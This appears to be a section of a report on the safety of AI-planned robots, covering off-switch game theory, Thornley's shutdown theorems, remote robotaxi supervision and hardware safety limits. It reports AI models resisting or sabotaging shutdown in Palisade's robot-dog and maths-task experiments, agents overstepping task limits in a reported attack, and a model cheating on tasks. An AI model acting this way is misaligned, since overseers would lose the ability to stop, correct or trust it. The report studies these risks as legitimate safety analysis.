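A modern robot's planner works much like a software agent. Hansen and Xu explain that developers give Gemini Robotics ER 2 access to the robot's movement software as a "tool", which the planner can call to move the robot. The planner can also search the web and call any other function the developer supplies. If those functions included placing orders or unlocking doors, the planner could exceed its instructions without moving the robot. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026) cites evidence that safe behaviour in conversation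 does not reliably carry over to models that act through tools.

Robots can also face pressure to finish their tasks. A hospital robot sent to fetch a blanket might find the cupboard locked. If its planner were as persistent as OpenAI's agents, the robot might take a key from someone's desk or pull the door until the lock broke. Google's planner is designed to track its progress and retry failed steps, which is useful when the gripper has slipped but could be harmful when the cupboard is locked for a good reason.

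Robots working in groups could also adopt goals from one another that no person wanted. Gemini Robotics ER 2 lets different robots communicate and divide up a job. If one robot asks another to clear a corridor, the second needs some way to tell whether a person wanted it cleared. The OpenAI agents often accepted goals from one another without checking, but it is not yet known whether robot planners do the same.

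However, several features of physical work make anything like the Hugging Face attack much less likely.

Slow feedback is probably the most important protection. A software agent can try an idea, read the error message and try something else within seconds, while hundreds of other agents do the same. In the tests by Leet and colleagues, a robot needed several minutes for one attempt and sometimes knocked the object out of reach. Parada describes jobs that last several minutes and involve hundreds of decisions, whereas the Claude models worked for at least ten hours. A robot therefore has little opportunity to develop an elaborate workaround, although this protection will weaken as jobs get longer. It also doesn't stop a robot from hurting someone with a single bad movement, and Feng and colleagues point out that physical actions are typically irreversible.

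A narrow set of skills also limits what a planner can do. A planner that can only drive, grip and release can't pick a lock, however many times it tries. The limit is weaker for planners that write their own code, as Claude did in Project Fetch, because they can combine basic commands in ways nobody listed.

Differences in training make the comparison less certain. The model behind most of the Hugging Face attack had learned to cheat on software tasks, whereas robot planners have additional training on physical ones. The tendency to cheat might not appear in a physical task such as finding a blanket. But it's hard to be confident about this without knowing what causes the tendency, and Anthropic could not find a single root cause for Mythos 5's biased reasoning. It did find that more alignment training reduced such reasoning in tests, so developers may be able to weaken the tendency before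 putting a model in a robot.

A robot's physical actions are also easier to see than a software agent's actions. The security alert that led OpenAI to uncover its agents' activity came on 19 July, more than two months after the first note on the company's message board, dated 12 May. An internal team had noticed some of the activity in late May, but the people who later handled the security response did not know how significant it was. Anyone walking past would notice a robot forcing open a cupboard, though they might not know whether it had permission, and they would not see what its planner did over the internet.

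Small physical violations seem plausible with today's planners, such as moving something the robot was told to leave alone or driving through a restricted area to finish a delivery. A long, coordinated campaign by robots is much less plausible. The incidents are evidence of how robots could come to take unauthorised actions. Better evidence would come from experiments in which a robot's planner can finish its task only by breaking a rule, similar to a trial that tested whether a robot dog's planner would interfere with its own shutdown.

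### Tests of judgement about physical safety

A planner that never exceeds its instructions can still hurt someone if it doesn't recognise danger. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues) presents ASIMOV-2.0, a Google DeepMind benchmark that tests whether models know common-sense facts about physical safety, such as that a box may be too heavy to lift or that a robot shouldn't hand hot coffee to a child.

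A newer version, ASIMOV-Agentic, tests models as planners. According to Google DeepMind's *Evals*, it measures whether a model refuses tasks that break its operating rules, stops the robot when hardware fails or a person comes too close, avoids giving the movement software tasks it probably can't do, and asks for human help when an instruction or scene is unclear. Asking for help is especially relevant to the locked cupboard because it gives the planner an acceptable alternative to finishing the job.

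Hansen and Xu report that Gemini Robotics ER 2 beat its predecessor and other leading models at following safety instructions and detecting people nearby. It also stopped a humanoid robot when a person approached and resumed work once the area was clear. These results are encouraging, but Google was testing its own product, and outperforming other models doesn't show that it is safe enough for a crowded kitchen.

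The planner's scores on other tests show why. It was 91.3% accurate at finding the moment of a key event in a video, such as when to stop pouring coffee, with an average error of 0.96 seconds. An arm moving at half a metre per second travels 48 centimetres in that time. When sorting video frames into five levels of progress towards finishing a task, the planner was right 57.4% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. That was better than competing models, but a robot with this planner would often misjudge how much of a job remained.

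Older tests produced much worse results. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) describes SafeAgentBench, in which the most cautious of eight systems refused only 10% of explicitly hazardous tasks. SafeAgentBench was among the first tests of its kind, so the figure probably understates what current models can do. The survey also describes AgentSafe, which found that many systems could perceive a hazard but did not use that information to plan safely. Barez and other researchers have found that robot planners' refusals are fragile, but that is evidence about misuse.

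Developers can add a separate model that allows or refuses each planned interaction. *HazardArena* (2026) tested two such models on safe and unsafe scenes. The results for the larger one, Qwen3-VL-32B, depended heavily on what information it had.

| Information given to the checker | Unsafe scenes refused | Safe scenes refused |
|---|---|---|
| Image and text | 83% | 14% |
| Text only | 92% | 25% |
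| Image only | 24% | 13% |

Given both an image and text, the checker did not let a robot insert a metal utensil into a power socket. But it allowed a robot to throw away valuables, because it did not classify the loss of property as harm.

False alarms could be a bigger practical problem than the table suggests. Suppose a robot receives 10,000 tasks, of which 100 are dangerous. A checker with these error rates would stop about 83 of the dangerous tasks and miss 17. It would also refuse about 1,370 of the 9,900 safe ones, so roughly 94% of its refusals would be mistakes, and many owners would switch it off. The proportion of dangerous tasks here is invented. The real proportion is probably lower in most homes, which would make the share of mistaken refusals even higher.

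Good scores on single scenes may also be a poor guide to a planner's judgement during a long job. Anthropic gave separate copies of Mythos 5 individual computer outputs from the incident, without the work that had led up to them. These copies were much more likely to recognise that the outputs came from a real system than the original had been after hours of pursuing its task. A robot planner could have the same weakness. It might recognise a child's hand in a single photograph as a reason to stop, yet find a reason to continue when it is halfway through making the tea.

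## Whether a person can step in or switch the robot off

When a robot's planner continues with something it should stop, a person may still be able to prevent the harm. That person has to notice the problem, understand what is happening, decide what to do and act before someone gets hurt. A failure at any of these steps makes the supervision useless.

Several such failures have involved driverless cars. In Tempe, Uber's operator looked up too late, and in San Francisco, the taxi was moving again before Cruise's remote assistants could respond. In a more recent case, a remote assistant replied in time but was wrong. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* cites a federal investigation which found that a Waymo car relied on the assistant's incorrect information and illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign extended.

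A good safety record can make it harder for a supervisor to stay alert. All of Tesla's robotaxis in California still have a safety driver behind the wheel, according to Understanding Robots' *Tesla is finally scaling up driverless robotaxi service*. The article points out that human drivers go tens of thousands of miles between serious crashes, so even 100 flawless rides are little evidence that a car is safe. But a safety driver will probably trust the car more after sitting through them.

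Requiring a person to approve every action doesn't necessarily prevent mistakes, because people tend to accept a machine's suggestions without checking them. Psychologists call this automation bias. Suppose a robot asks for approval 1,000 times a week and is wrong once. Someone who approves everything without looking will be right 99.9% of the time and will finish sooner than a colleague who checks. They may not notice the one bad request until it causes damage.

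### One person and many machines

Supervision gets much harder when one person is responsible for many robots. Suppose someone watches 40 robots in turn for one second each, so that each robot goes unwatched for 39 seconds out of every 40. If a dangerous situation takes five seconds to develop, the person has only about a one in eight chance of turning to the right robot during that time, and may then have less than a second to react.

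Companies can have the robots call for help, so that nobody needs to watch them continuously. But several robots may call at once. If each robot needs help 1% of the time, independently of the others, two or more out of 10 will need it at once about 0.4% of the time. With 40 robots, this happens 6% of the time, or about 14 times as often.

Sharing a pool of assistants across the whole fleet helps a lot. With 3,000 robots that each need help 1% of the time, an average of 30 would need it at any moment, and a pool of 70 assistants would almost never run out. But this holds only if the robots need help independently of one another. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco left groups of Waymo cars stopped at intersections. Waymo said the sudden increase in requests had overwhelmed its remote assistance (Thubron, *Tesla says its US-based robotaxi support is better than Waymo's Philippines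 team*). If 300 cars call at once and each call takes a minute, 70 assistants need more than four minutes to handle them all. Most of the cars can wait safely, but one might be blocking an ambulance.

### How many driverless taxis each assistant covers

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (February 2026) gives about 70 assistants on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about 43 cars per assistant. *40 robotaxi per operatör på Weride* (2026), an article in the Swedish trade publication Elektroniktidningen, gives comparable figures for two Chinese companies.

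| Company | Vehicles per remote assistant |
|---|---|
| Waymo | about 43 |
| WeRide, overall | 40 (10 a year earlier) |
| WeRide in Saudi Arabia | 3 |
| Pony.ai | 20 |

The Waymo figure includes cars that were parked or charging. Waymo's cars drove a combined 4 million miles or so a week, or roughly 24,000 miles every hour. If they averaged 15 mph while driving (an assumption), about 1,600 were driving at any moment, or 23 per assistant.

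These ratios will probably keep rising. Waymo had 3,500 cars by June (Axios, *Robotaxi rankings show Waymo lead, China's rise*, 2026). By October it had roughly 4,000 and reportedly planned to have 20,000 by the end of 2027 (Stumpf, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*, 2026). With 20,000 cars, Waymo would need about 470 assistants on duty to maintain February's ratio. If it had only 70, each would cover 286 cars. Regulation could limit the ratio. A commentator quoted by Human Progress says that China long required about one remote operator for every three cars, though it has since relaxed the rule. But covering more cars with each operator makes the service cheaper to run, and no robotaxi business is profitable yet, according to Elektroniktidningen.

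A high ratio of cars to assistants isn't necessarily dangerous. Waymo says its cars send fewer requests for help per mile than they used to, and if so, the company needs fewer assistants per car. This is hard to check because all seven companies that Markey's office questioned refused to disclose how often their assistants intervene. Without that number, 43 cars per assistant could mean the cars rarely need help or the assistants are overworked.

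### Why remote assistance is usually advice

Most of these companies don't let their remote assistants drive the vehicles. According to *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026), specialists at the driverless-truck company Aurora can only offer information or advice, for example about an unusual road closure. The truck follows a suggestion only if its own software finds a safe way to do so. If nobody replies, it makes a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway.

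One reason for this design is delay. Waymo's median one-way delay is about 150 milliseconds for assistants in the United States and 250 for those abroad. Video has to reach the assistant and a command has to travel back, so the round trip takes about 300 to 500 milliseconds. At 30 mph the car moves 4 to 7 metres in that time, and it moves further while the assistant reacts. Markey's report cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. The report gives average one-way delays of 100 to 300 milliseconds across the companies that answered, and a worst case of 500 at May Mobility.

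Remote connections can fail, so a car has to be able to reach a safe position without help. Interiano also points out that if the company's own staff can't steer or brake a truck remotely, an intruder can't either.

There are exceptions at low speed. Tesla told Markey in a letter that its operators can take direct control as a last resort, once the car is moving at no more than 2 mph, and can then drive it at up to 10 mph. Waymo has a tool for moving a stopped car onto the shoulder at 2 mph, but had never used it outside training when it replied to the senator. May Mobility's assistants can approve manoeuvres that the car may not do by itself, although the car's software still checks the approved action.

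Waymo's assistants answer questions from the cars' software but do not continuously monitor any car. A reply takes "a matter of seconds" on average, and the car usually resolves the question before the reply arrives. According to Waymo's letter, these requests aren't meant to help avoid collisions, so adding more assistants would not help with a sudden hazard.

The arrangement also depends on the car detecting that it has a problem, and a car that misinterprets a scene with high confidence is unlikely to request help. After a collision, Waymo's cars alert an assistant, but they are designed to pull over even if the assistant hasn't confirmed the collision. Pulling over is sensible after most collisions, but the Cruise car in San Francisco was pulling over when it dragged the woman.

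The companies say their cars would reject dangerous advice, but the Waymo car followed such advice when it passed the school bus. The system is difficult to design because a car must be able to refuse instructions to avoid repeating its assistant's mistakes, but it may then refuse correct ones too.

People can also correct a whole fleet after some of its robots make mistakes. Sega's *Waymo спря безпилотните таксита след инциденти* (2026), a Bulgarian news report, describes how California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways in November 2026. Three cars had entered a construction zone on 5 November, and the next day a Waymo car tried to get around police vehicles that were slowing traffic. Waymo then suspended commercial freeway trips in every market where it offered them. Such a correction works well against repeated errors, but it comes too late for the first person an error injures.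 It may also be slow, since the regulator said that similar incidents had occurred as early as 18 May.

### The off-switch game

Everything so far assumes that the robot stops when someone tells it to. Driverless cars are built to do so, but a more general planner might calculate that stopping would prevent it from finishing its task. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analysed when a robot would have a reason not to disable its off switch.

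In the model, a robot must decide whether to take an action that might be good or bad for a person. It can act without asking, propose the action and wait, or switch itself off. If it waits, the person can let it continue or switch it off. The robot's goal is to do what is best for the person, but it has incomplete information about what that is.

Suppose the action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Switching off is worth 0. If the robot acts alone, the expected value is

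0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) = 2.

If it waits, and the person knows whether the action is good, she allows it when it is worth +10 and switches the robot off when it is worth −10. The expected value is then

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

The robot gains 4 by deferring, because the person prevents the bad outcome. It therefore has a reason to keep the switch working, even though its only goal is to help her.

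In general, the gain from deferring is

E[π(U) × U] − max(E[U], 0).

A robot's incentive to let a person decide whether it acts can be written as E[π(U)U] − max(E[U], 0), where U is the action's value to the person, π(U) is the probability that she lets it go ahead, and E is the average over the robot's beliefs. The second term is the expected value of the robot's better alternative, which is either to act without asking or to switch itself off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the incentive is never negative if the person always chooses correctly, and that it is strictly positive if the robot also thinks the action could either help or harm her.

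A robot that is sure the action is worth +10 gains nothing by waiting for the person. It expects 10 either way, so it has no reason to preserve the switch. If it also thinks the person might switch it off by mistake, it has a reason to disable the switch.

To see how the two things interact, let p be the probability the robot gives to the action being good and e the probability that the person chooses wrongly. Deferring is then worth 10p − 10e, and acting alone is worth 20p − 10. As long as p is at least one half, the gain from deferring is

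10 × (1 − p − e).

The robot therefore gains by deferring only when the person's chance of being wrong is lower than the robot's estimate of its own. The table below shows the expected values for three levels of confidence.

| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Acts alone | Defers to someone who never errs | Defers to someone who errs 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 5 |
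| 95% | 9 | 9.5 | 8.5 |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 9 |

In the first row, the robot does better by ignoring the person only if she is wrong more than 40% of the time. In the second row, the threshold is 5%.

Sometimes a robot should ignore the person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which shouldn't give the toddler an off switch. But a robot's confidence may be misplaced. If it is 95% sure of actions that are good only 60% of the time, it will override people whose judgement is much better than its own. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes a fine balance in which the robot has to be uncertain enough to defer to people but not so uncertain that it is useless.

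The model is reassuring only about robots that try to do what is best for a person and treat her instruction to stop as evidence about what that is. Neither imitation nor training on a reward makes a robot uncertain about what people want. The model also assumes that waiting does no harm, which is reasonable for a robot about to rearrange a cupboard but not for a car that needs to brake.

### Thornley's theorems

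*The shutdown problem* (Thornley, 2024) considers a broader class of machines. Its theorems suggest that it is hard to create an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the pressing, and otherwise pursues its goals competently.

In his first theorem, an agent can leave the shutdown button alone, try to prevent someone from pressing it, or try to get it pressed. The choice affects only the probability that someone presses it. The agent will try to keep the button from being pressed if it prefers what it expects to happen otherwise, and will try to get it pressed if it prefers the outcome of being shut down.

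In an example with invented numbers, a robot values finishing a delivery at 10 and being shut down at 0. It thinks there is a 50% chance that someone will press the button if it does nothing, and a 10% chance if it interferes. Doing nothing is worth 5 and interfering is worth 9, so it interferes. (The theorem itself doesn't require the agent to calculate averages like this.)

The result depends on six assumptions about the agent, which in plain words are:

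- Its preference between two prospects does not change when other options become available.
- Its preferences are consistent, so that if it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
- It prefers a higher chance of the outcome it likes better.
- It doesn't mind exchanging one possible outcome for another that it likes equally well.
- It plans by predicting what it will do later and working backwards from there.
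- It doesn't care in itself whether it has interfered with the button, only about what happens as a result.

Thornley's second theorem suggests that an agent discriminating enough to be useful will often prefer one outcome to the other. According to the third, a patient agent will also give something up now to influence the button later, and the more patient it is, the more it will give up. The delivery robot would give up anything worth less than 4 for the chance to interfere. This is a problem for developers because they want robots patient enough to finish long jobs.

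The theorems' conclusions hold for any robot that meets their assumptions, but they don't show that any particular robot does. Thornley presents the theorems partly as a guide for designers, who can look for an assumption that a useful robot could safely violate.

Thorstad (2026) argues in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that a robot which cares about people's wishes might already violate the last assumption. He compares it with his dog, which would rather eat something disgusting off the pavement but drops it when told to. A robot might prefer to keep working but also prefer to stop once someone asks. The request can also change the robot's beliefs, since a person who urgently wants it to stop may know about a danger it has missed. The robot in the off-switch game defers for the same reason.

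Thorstad also thinks that some proposed solutions would make agents too much worse at their tasks. Cullen and colleagues, building on Thornley's work, trained simulated agents to have no preference between longer and shorter periods of operation. In one of Thorstad's examples, an agent collects coins in a game that lasts two steps, or five if it presses a button. An ordinary trained agent extends the game to collect more coins, while an agent trained to have no preference does so only half the time. By the same logic, a household robot with this training might not recharge before a long job.

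### A robot dog that sometimes resisted

Researchers call it shutdown resistance when an AI system prevents or delays its own shutdown. In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!*, Palisade Research tested for this on a physical robot. The researchers put a large language model in charge of a robot dog, with access to its camera and movement commands, and told the model to patrol a room. The room contained a red button that would shut the robot down.

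The model took action to prevent the shutdown when it detected someone pressing the button in 3 of 10 trials on the physical robot and 52 of 100 simulated trials. An explicit instruction to allow shutdown made this less common in simulation but did not eliminate it.

This is direct evidence that a language model controlling a robot can resist being switched off. It is weak evidence of how often that would happen elsewhere. With only 10 physical trials, the true rate in that set-up could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The robot had one task in one room, and nobody was in danger. The result also doesn't apply to a hardware emergency stop that cuts the power without involving the model.

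Palisade researchers Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2026) found similar behaviour in software. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* reports more than 100,000 trials with 13 models. The models were working through maths problems when they learned that requesting the next problem would shut them down. Some models interfered with the shutdown in up to 97% of trials, even when explicitly instructed not to.

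Thorstad reports that the three most capable models resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of trials when they had no instruction to allow it. When the user added that instruction, the rate fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that shutdown took priority over every other instruction reduced its rate to 2%. Models were less likely to follow an instruction to allow shutdown when it was in the system prompt, where developers usually put their standing rules, than when it was in the user's message.

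### Self-preservation or unclear instructions

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity* offers a simpler explanation for the software results, which is that the model's instructions were ambiguous. The researchers recreated the maths test with Gemini 2.5 Pro and read the model's written reasoning. Whenever the model failed to comply after a warning that it might have to shut down, it wrote that it needed to finish its task or save its progress. It had been instructed to solve the problems and to allow the shutdown, but not which mattered more.

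The researchers then made the instructions progressively clearer. They used a strict measure that counted any delay as a failure.

| Instructions to Gemini 2.5 Pro | Complied immediately |
|---|---|
| No advance warning about shutdown | 7% |
| Warning that a shutdown might come, with an order to comply | 84% |
| Statement that shutdown takes priority over the task | 100% |
| The same, plus news that a newer model will replace it | 100% |

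Each figure comes from 1,000 trials. The two clearest versions also removed the behaviour in OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, over 500 trials each. All three models complied every time when the shutdown came after they finished the task.

The Google DeepMind researchers conclude that the test is little evidence of a survival drive. A model driven above all to stay switched on should have resisted most when told it was about to be wiped and replaced. But they don't claim that their wording would work elsewhere, and they consider the original finding a legitimate reason for concern about accidents, in which unclear instructions lead to harm that neither the user nor the model intended.

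In the comments below the study, a critic objects that explicit instructions may only hide the underlying reasoning. A model could still recognise that staying on helps it finish its task, but give more weight to a clear order for now. A member of the team replies that reasoning about one assigned task doesn't amount to a general tendency towards self-preservation, and that the experiment is no evidence of one. The reply seems right about this experiment, but the critic is worried about models that plan much further ahead, which the experiment didn't test.

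Thorstad accepts that some current systems resist shutdown in some situations, and that future ones probably will too. He disputes the step from there to the claim that AI systems would resist when their actions were about to cause an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction. He gives four reasons why Schlatter and colleagues' results don't support it:

- The models were solving maths problems and would not have caused any significant harm by continuing.
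- It was a single study of a single task.
- Most of the resistance that remained after clearer instructions came from one model out of 13.
- The Google DeepMind researchers eliminated the behaviour by clarifying the instructions further.

This is a good argument against treating these tests as evidence of an approaching catastrophe. An experiment in which a model finishes a few extra maths problems can't show what that model would do if lives were at stake.

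### What the critics leave unanswered

Thorstad's argument is about existential catastrophe, but a robot can do serious harm far below that level. The Cruise taxi dragged a woman for only a few seconds. A robot arm that ignores a stop command until it finishes one movement could break someone's wrist. The injury is the same whether the robot continued out of self-preservation or because nobody had told it that stopping mattered more than the job.

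Unclear instructions are also normal outside a laboratory. The Google DeepMind researchers found the right wording only after reading the model's reasoning and trying several versions. Someone who asks a robot to tidy the kitchen is unlikely to add that shutdown takes priority over tidying. The manufacturer can add a standing rule, but Schlatter and colleagues found that models obeyed less reliably when the instruction was given that way. Neither Google DeepMind's tests nor Thorstad's paper involved a robot. In Palisade's simulated robot trials, an explicit instruction was not enough to ensure shutdown.

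By the same rule that applies to rare crashes, zero failures in 1,000 trials is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.3%. If a million robots each received one stop command a day, that could mean as many as 3,000 failures a day. The true rate may well be far lower, but showing this would take many more trials.

How well the tests predict behaviour in real use is also uncertain. Gemini often raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of a puzzle it was supposed to solve. It did so in 33% of the trials where it was given no warning and failed to comply, and in 89% of the smaller number of failures where it was given one. A model might resist shutdown more in a test than in real use if it treats resistance as the solution to a puzzle, or less if it treats the situation as a check on its obedience.

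Thorstad's reply to Thornley assumes that robots will give enough weight to people's clearly stated wishes. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face a month after his paper gave too little weight to the limits of their task. The incident doesn't refute his reply, though, because nobody had ordered the agents to shut down.

Finally, Thorstad is most confident about cases where both the request to stop and the reasons for it are clear. In an accident, a frightened bystander may only have time to shout or hit a button, and the robot has to stop without being given a reason. To find out whether today's planners do this reliably, researchers would need to interrupt physical robots without warning or explanation, halfway through many different jobs, and include cases where the planner's information gives good reason to believe the person is mistaken.

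## Safety limits that do not depend on the AI being right

A stop command is most reliable when it never passes through the robot's planner. A switch that cuts the current to the motors works whatever the planner has computed, so the software can't prevent the shutdown once someone has pressed it. Engineers can also enforce limits on speed, force and distance by adding a simple layer that checks each movement and overrides the learned software if the movement breaks a limit. Barez recommends such layers for robots that work near people. He thinks a robot shouldn't rely on a chatbot's logic to decide whether it is safe to swing a heavy metal arm near someone's face.

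A simple layer is attractive mainly because engineers can check it. A rule such as "stop if anything comes within one metre" depends on a single measurement, so engineers can test it across the whole range of that measurement and calculate how often the hardware that carries it out will fail. ISO 13849, a standard for machine safety controls, grades them by their failure rate. Performance Level d, its second-highest grade, allows less than one dangerous failure per million hours on average. Mantis Robotics (2026) announced in February that all the safety functions of its MR-1 robot arm were certified at that level. No developer can calculate a comparable figure for a vision-language-action model from its design.

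### Fences, light curtains and safe distances

The oldest such limit is a cage around the robot, with a gate that stops the machine when someone opens it. A light curtain does the same job with a row of light beams. The robot stops if anything interrupts a beam, so the curtain works without being able to distinguish a person from a falling box.

A curtain works only if the robot can stop before the person reaches it. Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards* gives the current formula for the minimum distance:

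S = K × T + D + Z

The minimum distance between a light curtain and a robot arm is the speed at which a person approaches multiplied by the time between the interruption of the curtain and the end of the dangerous movement, plus allowances for how far someone can reach past the curtain before it detects them and for other factors. The standard speed is 2 metres per second for a reaching arm and, according to the German accident insurers' association DGUV, 1.6 for walking. At the reaching speed, a curtain in front of a robot arm that takes 0.4 seconds to stop has to be at least 0.8 metres away, plus the allowances.

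Fences and light curtains let a robot move fast by keeping people out. For robots that share a space with people, A3's *ISO/TS 15066 Explained* lists the four techniques described in the technical specification ISO/TS 15066. The robot can stop and stay still while someone is in its area, move only when a person guides it by hand, keep its distance from people (speed-and-separation monitoring), or limit its power and force so that a collision does not injure anyone.

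Speed-and-separation monitoring uses sensors to track people and makes the robot slow down or stop before anyone gets too close. Marvel and Norcross, in *Implementing Speed and Separation Monitoring in Collaborative Robot Workcells*, discuss the specification's distance formula in detail. If speeds are constant until the robot brakes, it becomes

S = vₕ(Tᵣ + Tₛ) + vᵣTᵣ + B + C + Zₚ + Zᵣ

- vₕ is the person's speed towards the robot, and vᵣ is the robot's speed towards the person.
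- Tᵣ is the time the system takes to react, and Tₛ is the time the robot then takes to stop.
- B is the distance the robot travels while stopping.
- C is the intrusion allowance, the distance a hand or other body part can get into the monitored area before the sensor detects it.
- Zₚ and Zᵣ are the uncertainties in the positions of the person and the robot.

Suppose a person walks at 1.6 m/s towards a robot that is moving at 1.0 m/s. The robot takes 0.1 seconds to react, then 0.3 seconds and 0.15 metres to stop, and the last three terms add up to 0.2 metres. The minimum distance is

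1.6 × 0.4 + 1.0 × 0.1 + 0.15 + 0.2 = 1.09 metres.

More than half of this (0.64 metres) is distance the person walks, which the robot can't control. A slower robot needs less room because it stops sooner, but the benefit is limited. The table's figures apply to a robot that brakes equally hard at every speed.

| Robot's speed | Time to stop | Distance to stop | Minimum distance from a person |
|---|---|---|---|
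| 1.0 m/s | 0.30 s | 0.15 m | 1.09 m |
| 0.5 m/s | 0.15 s | 0.04 m | 0.69 m |
| 0.25 m/s | 0.075 s | 0.01 m | 0.51 m |

A robot must keep farther from people when it reacts slowly or moves fast. At 1.0 m/s, every extra tenth of a second of reaction time adds 26 centimetres to that distance, so a language model that needs several seconds to respond can't do this job. The MR-1 works without a fence and can reach 10 m/s. At that speed it would travel a metre in 0.1 seconds, more than its 90-centimetre reach, so its safety depends on slowing down well before anyone is close.

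### Why homes and hospitals need force limits

In a small kitchen, the counters might be 1.2 metres apart. A robot half a metre deep standing at one of them leaves 0.7 metres for everyone else. At 1.0 m/s it would have to stop whenever someone walked in, and even at 0.25 m/s it would have less than 20 centimetres to spare. A child running at 3 m/s would raise the minimum distance in the worked example from 1.09 to 1.65 metres. On a hospital ward, a robot that helps a patient out of bed has to touch the patient, so it cannot keep a minimum distance.

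The formula also assumes that the sensors detect the person. Koetsier (2026), in *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder*, reports a warning from Erikk Cass of the data company iMerit about homes with children, pets, clutter, changing light and half-hidden objects. A distance rule would not protect a toddler behind an open cupboard door until the sensors detected her.

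Where contact is unavoidable, engineers can limit how hard the robot pushes or hits. As Feng and colleagues note, ISO/TS 15066 lists how much force, pressure and energy the human body can tolerate. Lower speed helps a lot because the energy of a moving arm is ½mv², where m is its mass and v its speed, so halving the speed cuts the energy to a quarter. Padding also helps by spreading the force over a larger area.

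A force limit must still leave the robot strong enough to do useful work. Lifting a 60-kilogram patient takes about 590 newtons, and the same force in the wrong place could break a rib. A simple limit can't be high enough for the lift and low enough for every accidental contact unless the robot has some way to distinguish the two. A limit meant for a padded hand also gives little protection if the hand is holding a knife or a hot pan.

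### Operating areas, run-time monitors and emergency stops

A restricted operating area limits where the robot may go. Some operators, for example, keep their driverless taxis within districts they have mapped. Barez points out that roads have traffic laws and predictable layouts, which help engineers set safety limits in advance, whereas a kitchen or hospital room has no equivalent. A software boundary depends on the robot's estimate of its position, which can be wrong. Feng and colleagues mention that false GPS signals can corrupt this estimate. A physical barrier doesn't depend on it, and a stair gate would have stopped the robot that drove over the edge of a staircase in *Butter-Bench*.

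Run-time monitors check the robot's commands while it works. One mathematical tool for this, which Feng and colleagues include in their survey, is the control barrier function. Let h be the robot's distance from the nearest person minus a minimum of, say, 0.5 metres. The monitor allows a movement only if

dh/dt ≥ −αh

where dh/dt is the rate at which the margin h changes and α is a constant that the engineers choose. If α is 1 per second, a robot 1.5 metres away may approach at up to 1 m/s, and one 0.7 metres away at up to 0.2 m/s. At 0.5 metres it may not get any closer. When the policy orders something faster, the monitor substitutes the nearest movement that satisfies the rule. This works for any policy, however it learned, but only if the distance measurement is right and the robot has room to move away from someone who walks towards it.

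A monitor should have its own sensors. Suppose the planner orders a dangerous movement once every 1,000 hours and the monitor misses one in 1,000 of these. If the failures are independent, the robot makes a dangerous movement once every million hours. But if 5% of the dangerous orders happen because glare has blinded a camera that the monitor also uses, the monitor will miss those too, and the robot will make a dangerous movement about once every 20,000 hours.

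The hard-wired emergency stop is the simplest layer. It doesn't depend on the robot's estimate of the scene, because a person decides when to press it. Its weakness is that someone has to notice the danger and reach the button in time. It works best against continuing harm, such as an arm pinning someone to the floor, and offers almost no protection against a single fast blow.

### When cutting the power is dangerous

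An emergency stop relies on the machine being safe without power. This is usually true of a factory arm, whose brakes lock its joints, and of a robot on a wide wheeled base. But a two-legged humanoid stays upright only because its motors constantly correct its balance. In ZDNet Korea's *"휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화*, Carole Franklin, who directs standards development at the American trade association A3, says a safety standard has to cover new hazards, including falls after a loss of power.

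A 70-kilogram humanoid walking at 1 m/s has about 35 joules of kinetic energy. If its centre of mass is 0.85 metres above the floor, a complete fall releases about 580 joules, nearly 17 times as much. If the robot is 1.7 metres tall and can fall in any direction, its height replaces the 0.15 metres in the worked example, and the minimum distance rises from 1.09 to 2.64 metres. This does not include the distance a person could walk while the robot is falling.

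Existing safety standards don't fully cover balancing robots that move around factories. According to ISO's proposal for a new standard, the one for driverless industrial trucks excludes balancing robots, the one for industrial robots does not cover the risks of moving around, and the one for service robots does not cover industrial sites. The new standard, ISO 25785-1, is meant to fill this gap. According to ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, it covers machines that need active control to stay balanced and "could become unstable in the absence of power", whether they have two legs, four legs or wheels.

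In June 2026 the standard was still a committee draft, an early stage at which national experts comment on the text. Franklin said in February that more than 120 experts from 17 countries were working on it and aimed to publish it in about May 2028. Novanta's *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* dates the start of the three-year schedule slightly later, to July 2025, which would put publication in mid-2028. The standard will apply only in workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access, so it will not cover homes. It will also not cover robots that an operator steers entirely by remote control.

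Research on standards has lagged too. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most focused on physical safety, while fewer examined standards, cybersecurity or social effects. Koetsier expects humanoids to start working without fences within 18 months of October 2026, shortly before the standard is due. Until then, buyers of two-legged robots have to accept the risk of injury and damage from falls, according to an industry analysis in *International Robotic Safety Conference 2025*.

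Manufacturers have begun to work around the problem. In September 2026, Agility Robotics unveiled Digit 5, a robot that can lift 23 kilograms repeatedly and uses several cameras to watch for people. When it detects someone, it moves out of the way, stands still or sits down, behavior that *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) compares to cowering. Cutting the robot's power is much safer once it is sitting, because it has less far to fall.

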